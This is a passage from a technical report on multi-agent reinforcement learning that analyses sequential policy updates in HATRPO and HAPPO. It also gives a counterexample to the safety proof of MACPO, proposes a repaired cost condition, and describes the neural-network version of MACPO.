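with the same constant $C$ as in Schulman and colleagues' single-agent bound, computed from the joint advantage. In the first release of their work, *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), Gu and colleagues keep this scheme and add cost limits to each agent's choice.

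### Why the joint reward cannot fall

The proof treats the team as one agent whose action is the joint action, and then divides the result among its members. Write $D^m$ for the largest KL divergence over states between agent $m$'s old and new policies, and $D$ for the same quantity for the joint policy. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{k+1}) &\ge L_{\pi_k}(\pi_{k+1}) - C\,D && (1)\\
&\ge L_{\pi_k}(\pi_{k+1}) - C \sum_{m=1}^{n} D^m && (2)\\
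&= J(\pi_k) + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \big[\,G^m_k(\pi^m_{k+1}) - C\,D^m\,\big] && (3)\\
&\ge J(\pi_k). && (4)
\end{aligned}$$

Line (1) is Schulman and colleagues' bound applied to the joint policy. Line (2) holds because the agents' divergences add up in each state, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Line (3) replaces the joint advantage in the surrogate with the agents' shares. Line (4) holds because every bracket is at least zero, since agent $m$ could always have kept its old policy. Its divergence would then be zero, and so would its average share, whatever its predecessors did, because $Q^{1:m-1}_\pi$ is by definition the average of $Q^{1:m}_\pi$ over agent $m$'s old policy.

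The penalty covers only the change in which states the team visits, because the decomposition accounts exactly for how the new policies combine within a state. The two-agent game has no later states, so $C$ is zero and agents that take turns can make steps of any size without lowering the reward.

Line (3) requires each agent to know the new policies of its predecessors. If agent 2 in the game used agent 1's old policy, the two gains from always choosing 1 would add up to +0.70, while the true change is −1.75. The line also requires a shared reward, because all the shares must come from the same joint advantage. If agent 2 had its own reward, a positive bracket would give no information about how agent 2's change affects agent 1.

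Line (2) needs the product form of the joint policy, in which agents choose independently given the state. Line (4) needs each agent to have a policy that it can change without changing anyone else's. Sharing one network breaks this condition, because agent 2's update also changes agent 1's policy after agent 1 has finished updating. Kuba and colleagues show that sharing can also lower the best expected reward a team can earn. In their example, an even number $n$ of agents earns a reward of 1 only if the first half choose one action and the second half the other. A team with separate policies can always earn 1, but with one shared policy the best expected reward is $2/2^n$, which is less than 0.01 for eight agents.

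As with a single agent, line (1) needs exact advantages and the largest KL divergence over all states, not the average. The proof also assumes that every agent can base its choice on the full state. Zhong and colleagues assume this to keep the theory tractable, but in practice they give their agents partial observations, sometimes with a memory of earlier ones.

### Where the updates lead

The proof that reward does not fall holds for any order, even a fixed one. Kuba and colleagues draw the order at random so that they can also prove that every limit point of the sequence of joint policies is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. This second proof considers the agent that updates first. If every agent has some chance of going first, the team can't settle at a joint policy that one of them could improve alone.

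A Nash equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. In the first game, the agents are at an equilibrium when both choose 0 with probability exactly 0.6. Each agent's two actions then earn the same expected reward, so neither agent gains by changing alone. If both keep their policies, the team's expected reward stays at 0.8 when it could be 2. A small disturbance would move the agents away from this equilibrium, but some equilibria are more stable. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a game with three actions in which two agents start out likely to choose a joint action that is only locally optimal. Calculations show that sequential and simultaneous updates both make them more likely to choose it. The paper's algorithm also rewards agents for keeping their choices random, which gives them a chance of escaping.

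### Passing the changes along

The algorithm in the proof needs exact quantities for every state and joint action, so Kuba and colleagues derive two practical versions. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimization (HATRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit on each agent's average KL divergence, as TRPO does. Heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimization (HAPPO) follows PPO in removing the incentive to move an action's probability further than a set fraction from its old value.

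Both need each agent to take account of its predecessors' new policies, although the team has only run the old ones. Collecting new data after every agent's update would solve this, but it would multiply the amount of data by the number of agents. HATRPO and HAPPO reuse one batch and reweight it. For agent $m$, they multiply the estimated joint advantage of each recorded action by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m-1} \frac{\pi^j_{k+1}(a_j \mid s)}{\pi^j_k(a_j \mid s)},$$

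so joint actions that the predecessors have become more likely to take count for more. After its own update, agent $m$ multiplies the product by its own ratio and passes it to the next agent. One critic for the team is enough, because every agent starts from the same joint advantage.

In the game, suppose agent 1 raises its probability of choosing 1 from 0.3 to 0.6. Records in which it chose 1 now get a weight of 2, and the rest get 0.57. Without the weights, agent 2 would estimate the average advantage of choosing 1 as +0.35. With them, it estimates −0.55 for choosing 1 and +0.45 for choosing 0, so it correctly shifts toward choosing 0.

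The weights average 1, but they spread out as more agents update. If each predecessor moves one of two actions from probability 0.5 to 0.6, its ratio is 1.2 or 0.8, and the product of 16 such ratios has a mean square of about 1.9. If each moves that probability to 0.75, the mean square is about 36. A few records then dominate the estimate, and agents late in the order learn from very noisy data.

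*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) proves that the growth can be exponential in the number of agents. In its example, a team receives a reward of 1 if at least half its members choose a particular action and −1 otherwise. All the agents use the same advantage estimate, so they all move in the same direction and their ratios compound. Under the new policies, the expected product of ratios for the seventeenth agent in the order is at least 328. Le and Ta also measured the variance of HAPPO's advantage estimates on two simulated robots, one with its joints divided among 8 agents and the other, a humanoid, among 17. The variance grew roughly exponentially with an agent's place in the order and peaked at about a million on the humanoid. The random order spreads the high variance among the agents over time but does not reduce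 it in any one round.

Le and Ta clip the reweighted advantage to limit how far it can fluctuate, which lowers the variance of the estimate but makes it biased. They prove a monotonic bound for the clipped objective, show that it converges to approximate Nash equilibria, and report better results than the baselines in most of their test environments. Another approach avoids the ratios by letting each agent's policy depend on the actions that earlier agents have just chosen. Agents must then know those actions when they act, which may not be possible for robots that have only their own sensor readings.

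### How much the order matters in practice

Kuba and colleagues compared HATRPO and HAPPO with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams that updates all agents at the same time. On three StarCraft combat tasks, every method won 100% of its games, so those tasks did not show which was better. On simulated robots with a different agent for each body part, HATRPO and HAPPO earned higher rewards than MAPPO, and their lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO ended with lower rewards when the agents updated in a fixed order than in a random one, particularly on a six-agent task. The fixed-order version still did better than MAPPO, as did a version of HATRPO in which all agents shared one network.

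Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Order Matters* that HAPPO's guarantee covers the team's whole round of updates, not each agent's step, so one agent's update may undo some of the improvement from earlier ones. The reweighting corrects for what the predecessors do in the current state, but the advantages assume that the whole team follows its old policies afterwards. This leaves an error that depends on how much the predecessors' policies have changed, and a later agent cannot reduce it by taking a smaller step. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, agent-by-agent policy optimization (A2PO), also corrects for the predecessors' changes at later time steps, using ratios capped at 1. It chooses the order by a partly greedy rule, and it outperformed their baselines on all four sets of benchmark tasks. A wholly greedy rule might never let some agents go first, in which case Kuba and colleagues'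 argument for convergence to a Nash equilibrium would not apply.

Wang and colleagues also compare worst-case errors in the predicted reward. The table simplifies their bounds by assuming that each of the $n$ agents has the same probability $\alpha$ of disagreeing with its old policy and that the largest advantage is the same throughout. RPISA collects new data after each agent's update. CoPPO updates all agents at once but uses a surrogate for the joint policy.

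| Method | Agents update | New data for each agent | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPISA with PPO | in turn | yes | $nC\alpha^2$ |
| A2PO | in turn | no | $\tfrac{1}{2}n(n+1)C\alpha^2$, plus the error of its correction |
| HAPPO | in turn | no | $n^2C\alpha^2$ |
| CoPPO | together | no | $n^2C\alpha^2$ |
| MAPPO | together | no | $4n\alpha \max\lvert A_\pi\rvert/(1-\gamma)$ |

CoPPO's bound is the same as HAPPO's, so taking turns is not the only way to get a guarantee for the team. According to Le and Ta, CoPPO has the same variance problem, which it handles by clipping twice. MAPPO's bound is proportional to $\alpha$, so it cannot guarantee an improvement however small the steps are. That bound is pessimistic for the two-agent game, where the error from updating together was only $5h^2$. The ranking also depends on how the change in policy is measured. For 50–50 choices, each agent's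 KL divergence is about $2\alpha^2$, so Kuba and colleagues' penalty for eight agents is about $16C\alpha^2$, compared with the table's $36C\alpha^2$ for A2PO and $64C\alpha^2$ for HAPPO.

These bounds all require small steps, but a later proof needs no penalty. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) notes that Kuba and colleagues had derived HATRPO and HAPPO only as approximations to the algorithm that had a proof. Zhong and colleagues present the newer theory in full. If every agent's average share of the advantage is non-negative in every state, given its predecessors' new policies, then the team's average advantage is also non-negative in every state. As with a single agent, the reward then cannot fall. An agent that can set its policy separately in each state will meet this condition when it maximizes its surrogate, because it could keep its old policy in any state where a change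 would do harm.

On this basis, Zhong and colleagues prove monotonic improvement for the update rules of HATRPO and HAPPO themselves, including HATRPO's limit on average KL divergence. The proof still assumes exact advantages and exact maximization. It also assumes that the policy in one state can be changed without changing it in others, which is generally not possible with a neural network because the same parameters determine its actions in every state.

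## Does the MACPO safety proof hold, and what does it assume?

The theoretical algorithm behind MACPO adds cost limits to Kuba and colleagues' sequential update. Their proof that reward never falls carries over almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues' new proof that costs stay within their limits relies on an inequality that is false in general, because it leaves out the direct effect of one agent's new behaviour on another agent's future costs. The correct inequality is not hard to write down, but it requires more of the agents. The details below follow the February 2022 version of the preprint, where the main pieces are Algorithm 1, Lemma 4.3, Theorem 4.4 and Remark B.1.

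### Predicting one agent's cost

Agent $i$ needs to know how far its expected cost can rise when the whole team changes its policies. Gu and colleagues start with a surrogate for the change in cost number $j$ that agent $i$'s own new policy causes:

$$S^i_j(\pi'^i) = \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_{a_i} \pi'^i(a_i \mid s)\, A^i_{j,\pi}(s, a_i).$$

$A^i_{j,\pi}(s,a_i)$ is the own-action cost advantage, averaged over the other agents' old policies. For the first robot at the crossing, it was +0.25 for "go" and −0.25 for "wait", so raising the robot's probability of going from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the surrogate by 0.05.

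Lemma 4.3 then bounds the true cost of any new joint policy $\pi'$:

$$J^i_j(\pi') \le J^i_j(\pi) + S^i_j(\pi'^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{m=1}^{n} D^m, \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma M^i_j}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $M^i_j$ is the largest absolute value of agent $i$'s own-action cost advantage in any state, and $D^m$ is again the largest KL divergence over states between agent $m$'s old and new policies. Agent $i$'s own policy change affects both the surrogate and the penalty, while the other agents' changes affect only the penalty. The penalty is second order, so if the other agents halve their steps, their part of it falls to about a quarter.

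If the lemma were true, the other agents could protect agent $i$ just by keeping their KL divergences small, without predicting how their new actions affect it.

### The allowed policies and the radius

Algorithm 1 keeps Kuba and colleagues' random agent order and penalized reward gain. It also computes the cost advantages of the current joint policy $\pi_k$ and the coefficients $\nu^i_j$, and it restricts each agent to a set of policies. For the $m$-th agent in the order, a policy $\pi^m$ belongs to the set if it meets two conditions.

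The agent's own bound must stay within its limit, counting the steps that its predecessors have already taken:

$$J^m_j(\pi_k) + S^m_j(\pi^m) + \nu^m_j \sum_{l=1}^{m} D^l \le c^m_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

And its KL divergence $D^m$ must be no larger than a radius $\delta^m$, which protects everyone else. To find the radius, the agent works out how much allowance each of the others has left:

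$$r^i_j = c^i_j - J^i_j(\pi_k) - S^i_j - \nu^i_j \sum_{l=1}^{m-1} D^l .$$

The term $S^i_j$ is the surrogate change of an agent's new policy if that agent has already updated, and zero otherwise. The radius is the smallest value of $r^i_j / \nu^i_j$ over all other agents and their costs.

An example with two robots and invented numbers shows how the two conditions work together. Robot 1 has a slack of 0.05 and a coefficient of 2, and robot 2 has a slack of 0.08 and a coefficient of 4. Robot 1 updates first, and its radius is robot 2's slack divided by robot 2's coefficient, 0.08 / 4 = 0.02. If robot 1 chooses a policy with a divergence of 0.01 that raises its surrogate cost by 0.02, it uses 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of its slack. That leaves 0.01, so robot 2's radius is 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. If robot 2 uses all of this radius, the bound on robot 1's cost rises by another 0.01 and reaches its limit.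 Under its own condition, robot 2's surrogate cost can then rise by up to 0.08 − 4 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.02.

The preprint's pseudocode mistakenly multiplies the predecessors' steps by the predecessors' own coefficients. The lemma and the proof of Theorem 4.4 require the coefficient of the agent whose cost is being bounded, so the formula above uses that one.

The steps are very small. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is 39,600. With a slack of 1, the radius would be about 0.000025, which lets an agent change a probability of 0.5 by about 0.0036. An agent with no slack also reduces every other agent's radius to zero, so the others cannot change their policies, even in ways that would lower that agent's cost. The best joint policy often has an agent exactly at its limit, as at the crossing, where that policy uses the whole limit of 0.3.

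### The argument for both guarantees

Theorem 4.4 claims both monotonic improvement and a feasible joint policy in every round.

Gu and colleagues argue that each round of updates preserves feasibility. If $\pi_k$ is feasible, every allowance starts at zero or above, so the first agent's radius is not negative. Each agent then chooses a step that keeps every agent's allowance, including its own, at zero or above. After the last agent has updated, the right-hand side of Lemma 4.3 is at most $c^i_j$ for every agent and cost. By the lemma, the true costs are no higher, so $\pi_{k+1}$ is feasible and the next round can begin.

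The argument for reward is the one Kuba and colleagues give, plus the fact that each agent's old policy is always in its allowed set. This holds because the radii of the agents updated earlier leave enough allowance for the agent to keep its old policy.

So the reward argument does not use Lemma 4.3 to predict any cost. It requires only that the algorithm's own cost calculations be consistent, and it holds in any round that starts from a feasible policy. The safety argument does depend on the lemma, because if the lemma's bound is too low, an update can satisfy every condition in Algorithm 1 and still break a limit.

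### The missing term

Gu and colleagues prove the lemma by applying Schulman and colleagues' single-agent bound to the team as if it were one agent. They replace the joint-action cost advantage with agent $i$'s own-action cost advantage. This advantage depends only on $a_i$, so averaging it over the team's new joint actions is the same as averaging it over agent $i$'s new actions, which gives $S^i_j$. They then replace the squared probability of disagreement with the KL divergence and split the divergence among the agents.

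The substitution of the own-action advantage is the mistake. Schulman and colleagues' bound begins with the performance-difference identity, in which the values of successive states cancel. The cancellation works only if the advantage of an action accounts for the state that really follows it. The own-action advantage is

$$A^i_\pi(s,a_i) = C^i(s,a_i) + \gamma\, \bar V^i(s,a_i) - V^i_\pi(s),$$

where $\bar V^i(s,a_i)$ is the expected cost value of the next state if the others act by their old policies. (The index $j$ drops out when an agent has one cost.) But the others have changed their policies too, and the next state depends on what they do now. With this advantage, the identity has a second sum:

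$$J^i(\pi') - J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^i_\pi(s_t, a_{i,t})\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\big(V^i_\pi(s_{t+1}) - \bar V^i(s_t,a_{i,t})\big)\Big].$$

The second sum measures how much better or worse the next states are for agent $i$ because its teammates behave differently. It is first-order in the changes in their policies. Lemma 4.3 omits this sum and has only a second-order penalty to cover it.

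The error is easy to miss because, given the state, each agent's immediate cost really does depend on its own action alone.

### A counterexample

The following example is this report's own calculation. Each episode has at most two steps. In the first, robot 2 crosses an aisle with probability $p$ and otherwise waits. If it crosses, robot 1 is boxed in and incurs a cost of 1 on the next step, whatever it does. If robot 2 waits, the episode ends without cost. The example fits Gu and colleagues' model because robot 1's cost depends only on the state and its own action.

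With $\gamma = 0.9$, robot 1's expected cost is $0.9p$. If robot 2 raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the cost rises from 0.09 to 0.27.

Robot 1's actions don't affect its cost, so its own-action cost advantage is zero in every state. The surrogate change and the coefficient $\nu$ are therefore also zero. Lemma 4.3 then gives an upper bound of 0.09 on robot 1's new cost, but the true cost is 0.27. The missing sum accounts for the full difference of $0.9 \times (0.3 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.18$.

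Updating the robots in turn doesn't help. If robot 1 went second and measured its cost again after robot 2's change, it would find a cost of 0.27 that it can't reduce.

The radius formula divides by $\nu$, which is zero here, so the example may depend on a degenerate case. To give robot 1 a little influence, suppose that in the first step it also chooses between two routes, one free and one that costs 0.001, and takes each half the time. Robot 1's expected cost is now $0.9p + 0.0005$, its own-action advantages in the first step are +0.0005 and −0.0005, and $\nu = 4 \times 0.9 \times 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.18$. Robot 1 keeps its policy and robot 2 raises $p$ from 0.1.

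| New $p$ | True rise in robot 1's cost | Rise that the lemma allows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.021 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.0066 | 14 |
| 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.000094 | 95 |
| 0.101 | 0.0009 | 0.000001 | about 900 |

The last column grows as the steps shrink because the true rise is proportional to the step, while the lemma's allowance is proportional to the step's square. Smaller steps therefore do not make the lemma hold. A larger constant does not either, because for any coefficient $K$ in place of 0.18, the allowance falls below the true rise once robot 2's step is smaller than about $0.16/K$.

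### Does the theorem fail as well?

Theorem 4.4 could still hold even though the lemma is false, because Algorithm 1 might never take the steps where the lemma fails. To test this, suppose the team earns a reward of 1 whenever robot 2 crosses, and robot 1's cost limit is 0.12. At $p = 0.1$ robot 1's cost is 0.0905, so its slack is 0.0295 and robot 2's radius is 0.0295 / 0.18 ≈ 0.16. A jump to $p = 0.3$ has a KL divergence of 0.12, which is within that radius, so Algorithm 1 counts it as safe. But the jump would raise robot 1's cost to 0.27, more than twice its limit.

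Robot 2 doesn't make the jump, because the penalty in its reward objective is steep, with a coefficient of 324. Its best step raises $p$ by only about 0.0003. That step adds about 0.00025 to robot 1's cost, but the lemma deducts less than 0.0000001 from robot 1's slack for it. Robot 2 keeps raising $p$ by about 0.3% of its value each round. After about a hundred rounds, robot 1's cost is just below its limit, and the next step, which the radius still allows, takes the cost over 0.12.

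So Theorem 4.4 is false for this game. The violation is tiny, less than 0.0004, because the reward penalty happens to keep the steps short. But the algorithm cannot correct it, because robot 1's slack is now negative, which makes robot 2's radius negative too. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so robot 2 has no allowed policy, not even its old one.

Larger steps cause larger violations. The neural-network version of MACPO replaces the penalties with a fixed KL limit. If that limit were 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used for a single agent, robot 2 could raise $p$ to about 0.148 in one update, and robot 1's cost would reach about 0.13 in the first round.

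### When the original lemma is sound

Lemma 4.3 is correct whenever the missing sum is zero or negative, and there are recognizable situations in which that happens.

The safety proof holds if agent $i$ is the only agent that changes its policy. The other agents then still follow the policies under which agent $i$'s own-action advantage is defined, and the problem reduces to a single-agent one.

It also holds if the others' actions make no difference to agent $i$'s expected future cost under the old joint policy, in any state. Robots that work in separate cells satisfy this condition. Single-decision tasks also satisfy it, because the only cost is immediate and depends on the agent's own action. The KL penalty is still needed in such cases, because teammates could steer agent $i$ into states that were equally costly under its old policy but are costlier under its new one. This is a second-order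 effect, which the penalty covers.

Outside these cases, the lemma's conclusion can still hold by chance, for example when teammates become more careful. But the lemma is unreliable when agents can interfere with each other, and such interference is the main reason to use a multi-agent safety method. Examples include two robots at a crossing and several agents that each control a leg of the same robot.

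### A bound that works

The repair is to go back to the joint-action cost advantage. Treat the team as one agent whose action is $\mathbf{a}$, and agent $i$'s cost as one of that agent's costs. Schulman and colleagues' bound then applies without any substitution:

$$J^i_j(\pi') \le J^i_j(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi'(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, A^i_{j,\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \tilde\nu^i_j \sum_{m=1}^{n} D^m ,$$

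where $\tilde\nu^i_j$ has the same form as $\nu^i_j$ but takes the largest advantage over joint actions.

In the first version of the counterexample, robot 1's joint-action cost advantage is 0.9 − 0.09 = +0.81 when robot 2 crosses and −0.09 when it waits. If robot 2 crosses with probability 0.3, the average is 0.3 × 0.81 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.18, which is exactly the rise in cost. The bound adds a penalty to this average. For a step this large, the penalty is about 34, although robot 1's cost can never exceed 0.9, so the bound is true but uninformative. The bound becomes useful for small steps because the surrogate already contains the whole first-order effect.

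Algorithm 1 needs a different cost condition to use this bound. The decomposition that splits the joint reward advantage among the agents works for costs too. Write $S^{i,l}_j$ for agent $l$'s share of the change in agent $i$'s cost, computed with the new policies of agent $l$'s predecessors. The $m$-th agent in the order may then adopt a policy only if

$$J^i_j(\pi_k) + \sum_{l=1}^{m} \big[\,S^{i,l}_j + \tilde\nu^i_j D^l\,\big] \le c^i_j \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and cost } j.$$

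This condition restores both guarantees. Keeping its old policy adds nothing to any of the sums, so an agent always has an allowed choice if the round began with a feasible policy. Once the last agent has updated, the left-hand side is the correct bound on each agent's cost, and the reward argument still holds. Like the counterexample, this derivation is original, and it still assumes exact quantities.

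In the version where robot 1 has some influence, the new condition would let robot 2 raise $p$ from 0.1 to about 0.104 in the first round, whereas the old condition allows a jump to 0.3. The reward penalty makes robot 2 take a much smaller step anyway, so the new condition has no effect until robot 1's slack is nearly gone. After that, it shortens the steps, and robot 1's cost approaches 0.12 without exceeding it.

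The repaired rule requires each agent to predict and limit its effect on every agent's costs. Robot 2 must know how crossing affects robot 1, whereas the original rule required it to know only robot 1's remaining allowance and coefficient. With eight agents and one cost each, every agent makes eight cost predictions, for a total of 64 in a round. Centralized training can supply the information because the algorithm records every agent's actions and costs, but an agent that learns only from its own data cannot check the condition.

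The repaired rule is also more flexible because it distinguishes helpful changes from harmful ones. When an agent slows down near a teammate, it frees some of that teammate's slack for agents that update later. The original radius treats every change by a teammate as a possible harm of the same size.

A cruder repair would keep the own-action advantage and add a first-order penalty for the other agents' changes. The penalty is $2\max|A^i_j(s,\mathbf{a})|/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of each other agent's largest probability of disagreeing with its old policy. Agents could then still use a simple radius. In the counterexample, however, this penalty is 3.24 while the true rise is 0.18. The allowed step also shrinks in proportion to the slack, so a team near its limits would learn very slowly.

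### When agents share one cost

A related fault appears when the team has a single cost that depends on every agent's actions. Gu and colleagues' model excludes this case, but designers often want a shared cost. Zheng and colleagues use a team-wide cost for their payload robots and write MACPO's update in shared-cost notation, with a separate approximate problem and cost constraint for each agent.

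Suppose ten robots each enter a walkway with probability 0.1, and the shared cost is the number of robots in it. The expected cost is 1.0, so a limit of 1.02 leaves a slack of 0.02. For each robot, entering has an own-action cost advantage of +0.9 and staying out has −0.1, so raising its probability of entering to 0.12 gives a surrogate change of 0.12 × 0.9 − 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.02, which exactly fits the slack. All ten robots make this calculation against the same old policies, so each finds the same 0.02 available. If all of them use it, the expected cost rises to 1.2, an increase of ten times the slack. With $n$ agents, the team can raise the cost by $n$ times the slack, or more if the agents' actions make each other's worse. At the crossing, two changes that each added 0.05 alone added 0.11 together.

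The theoretical form of Algorithm 1 partly protects against this. Its KL penalties make steps of that size impossible at $\gamma = 0.9$, and if the first robot uses up its whole allowance, the second robot's radius is zero. But if an amount $r$ of the first robot's allowance is left, the radius is $r/324$, which lets the second robot raise its probability by about $\sqrt{0.18\,r/324}$. When $r$ is below about 0.0006, this increase is larger than $r$, so the second robot can use more than the team has left. The neural-network version has neither the penalties nor this radius. It has a fixed KL limit, but a limit of 0.01 would not stop the ten robots, because each robot's change has a divergence of only 0.002.

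The repaired condition handles a shared cost without further change, because every agent adds its share to the same sum. Once the first robot has used 0.02 of the room under the limit, the second cannot use it again.

### Starting safe, and staying in line

The pseudocode of Algorithm 1 includes a comment that unsafe initial policies are allowed, with a reference to the experiments, but the radius formula does not support this. If a robot with a coefficient of 2 starts 0.1 over its limit, every other robot's radius is −0.05, so none of them has an allowed policy. Remark B.1 guarantees a non-negative first radius only when the current joint policy is feasible. The theorem's safety guarantee also includes the initial policy $\pi_0$, so the theorem cannot apply to a team that starts out unsafe.

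In the experiments, an agent that cannot meet its constraint takes a recovery step like CPO's. This is reasonable in practice, but Theorem 4.4 does not cover it.

The proof also assumes that every agent follows the update rule. One agent's safety depends on all the others computing a radius from that agent's slack and staying within it. An agent that updates by a different rule, or at the same time as the others, can use up slack that they were relying on for their own updates.

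### What later work says about the proof

Later papers repeat the claim without the qualification it needs. The 2023 journal article still presents feasibility at every iteration as a theoretical guarantee. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same first author as the MACPO paper, says the algorithm improves monotonically and theoretically satisfies the safety constraints during each iteration. Zhao, Yang and colleagues repeat the guarantee in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, although they claim only an approximate bound on the worst violation for their own method.

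Zheng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are more careful. They accept that the theoretical procedure has bounds on reward and cost "under its assumptions", but add that practical updates do not guarantee constraint satisfaction on every trajectory. They attribute this to sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches. These all matter, but the missing term would still be a problem even if an implementation removed them.

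There appears to be no published correction. The counterexample applies to any version of the proof that bounds an agent's cost with the own-action advantage and a KL penalty.

The table lists what the guarantees need. Only the requirement about teammates' influence is absent from Gu and colleagues' own account.

| Assumption | Where the argument uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees the full state | Policies are functions of the state, and the KL divergences are maxima over all states | Agents with partial views or memory fall outside the proof as stated |
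| Exact advantages | In the surrogates, the penalties and the radius | An agent can underestimate a cost and overstep its limit |
| Shared reward | One joint reward advantage to split among the agents | One agent's gain can be another's loss, so team reward can fall |
| Costs that depend on the agent's own action | Definition of the cost surrogate | Agents can spend the same slack several times; the repaired condition prevents this |
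| Teammates' actions do not change an agent's expected future cost (unstated) | Lemma 4.3 | Limits can break even with exact quantities; the repaired condition prevents this |
| A feasible starting policy | Non-negative radius, and old policies that remain allowed | Some agents may have no allowed policy |
| Sequential updates that every agent follows | Running totals of slack and KL divergence | Nothing limits what one agent's change does to the others' costs |

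## What changes when MACPO is run with neural networks?

The proofs for Algorithm 1 need the advantage of every action in every state and the largest KL divergence over all states. Nobody can compute these for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. The version of MACPO that Gu and colleagues ran estimates some of these quantities from recorded experience and drops others. Each agent's policy is a neural network whose parameters (adjustable numbers) determine the action probabilities in every state. An agent updates its policy by adding a vector $x$ to its parameters.

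In each round the team runs its current joint policy $\pi_k$ and records a batch of experience. The agents then take turns in a random order, and agent $m$ looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi^m}\; G^m_k(\pi^m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^m_j(\pi_k) + S^m_j(\pi^m) \le c^m_j \text{ for every } j, \qquad \bar D^m \le \delta .$$

$G^m_k$ is the surrogate reward gain and $S^m_j$ the surrogate change in the agent's own cost, as before. $\bar D^m$ is the agent's KL divergence averaged over the states that the old joint policy visits, and $\delta$ is a number the designer fixes in advance.

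Gu and colleagues describe this as relaxing the KL limit from the worst state to the average state. Under an average limit, a policy can change drastically in states that the team rarely visits. If one recorded state in 1,000 is a crossing and a robot changes its policy only there, an average limit of 0.0065, which Gu and colleagues used for their simulated walking and running robots, allows a divergence of 6.5 at the crossing. The robot could then go from a 50–50 choice between two actions to less than one chance in a million of taking one of them. Averaging alone does not necessarily invalidate the guarantees, because Achiam and colleagues' single-agent bounds hold for average divergences as long as the update keeps its penalties.

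The practical problem, however, drops the KL penalties in Algorithm 1. Algorithm 1 subtracts a KL penalty from each agent's reward gain. Without it, line (4) of the reward proof fails, because an agent can ensure that its surrogate gain is not negative, but not that the gain exceeds the possible error. Algorithm 1 also adds a KL penalty to each agent's predicted cost. Without this penalty, an agent's surrogate cost can use up all its slack and leave no margin for error, as in CPO.

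The fixed $\delta$ also replaces the radius that Algorithm 1 computes from the teammates' slack, so an agent's step no longer depends on how close the others are to their limits. In the earlier example, robot 2 boxes in robot 1 whenever it crosses the aisle, and Algorithm 1 stopped robot 2 once robot 1 was slightly over its limit of 0.12. In the practical version, robot 2 has no cost of its own, so it raises its probability of crossing as far as $\delta$ permits each round. Within a few dozen rounds it crosses almost every time, and robot 1's cost is about 0.9.

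### Choosing the step

Even the simplified problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. MACPO therefore uses CPO's straight-line approximations of reward and cost and its quadratic approximation of the KL divergence:

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_j + b_j^\top x \le 0 \text{ for every } j, \qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta .$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate reward, and $b_j$ is the gradient of the surrogate for cost $j$. The number $d_j$ is the current value of cost $j$ minus its limit, or the negative of the slack. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence.

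The solution has the form

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}\Big(g - \sum_j \mu_j b_j\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu_j$ are Lagrange multipliers. $\mu_j$ is the price of cost $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. MACPO finds them by solving the dual problem, an equivalent problem whose only unknowns are the multipliers. With one cost there are just two unknowns, however many parameters the network has, and a formula gives the answer.

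For example, suppose there are two parameters, with $g = (1, 1)$, $b = (1, 0)$, $H$ the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.005$, which limits the length of $x$ to 0.1. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.071, 0.071), which raises the predicted reward by 0.141 and the predicted cost by 0.071. If the slack is only 0.05, the best step is (0.05, 0.087). This raises the predicted reward by 0.137, almost as much, because the agent moves further in the second parameter, which doesn't affect cost. The multiplier $\mu$ on the cost limit is 0.42.

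The number of entries in $H$ grows with the square of the number of network parameters, so a network with 5,000 parameters would need a matrix of 25 million entries. MACPO avoids inverting $H$ by using the conjugate gradient method, which is iterative and needs only products of $H$ with vectors. In practice it stops after a limited number of steps, so the direction it finds is approximate.

With these replacements, we can no longer assume, as in line (4), that each agent finds the exact maximum of its objective. The linear approximation of cost can also allow a step that violates the surrogate constraint. The quadratic approximation does the least harm at these settings, because it almost exactly matches the true divergence when that is near 0.0065. For a larger step, such as moving the probability of one of two options from 0.5 to 0.9, it gives a divergence of 0.32 instead of 0.51.

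### Line search and recovery

As in CPO, a backtracking line search then shortens the step until it improves the surrogate reward and meets the constraints, as estimated from the recorded batch. This corrects most of the error from the linear approximations but leaves no margin for error in the surrogates. Because the same batch produced the step, a step that looks good only because of sampling error may well pass.

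*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) tested single-agent CPO with and without its line search, using a KL limit of 0.01. Removing the line search tended to make the reward vary more, especially on a task in which a simulated point robot moves in a circle, but the agent learned to satisfy its constraints slightly faster. The paper explains that the line search usually shortens the steps, and conjectures that removing it would have little effect with a lower KL limit.

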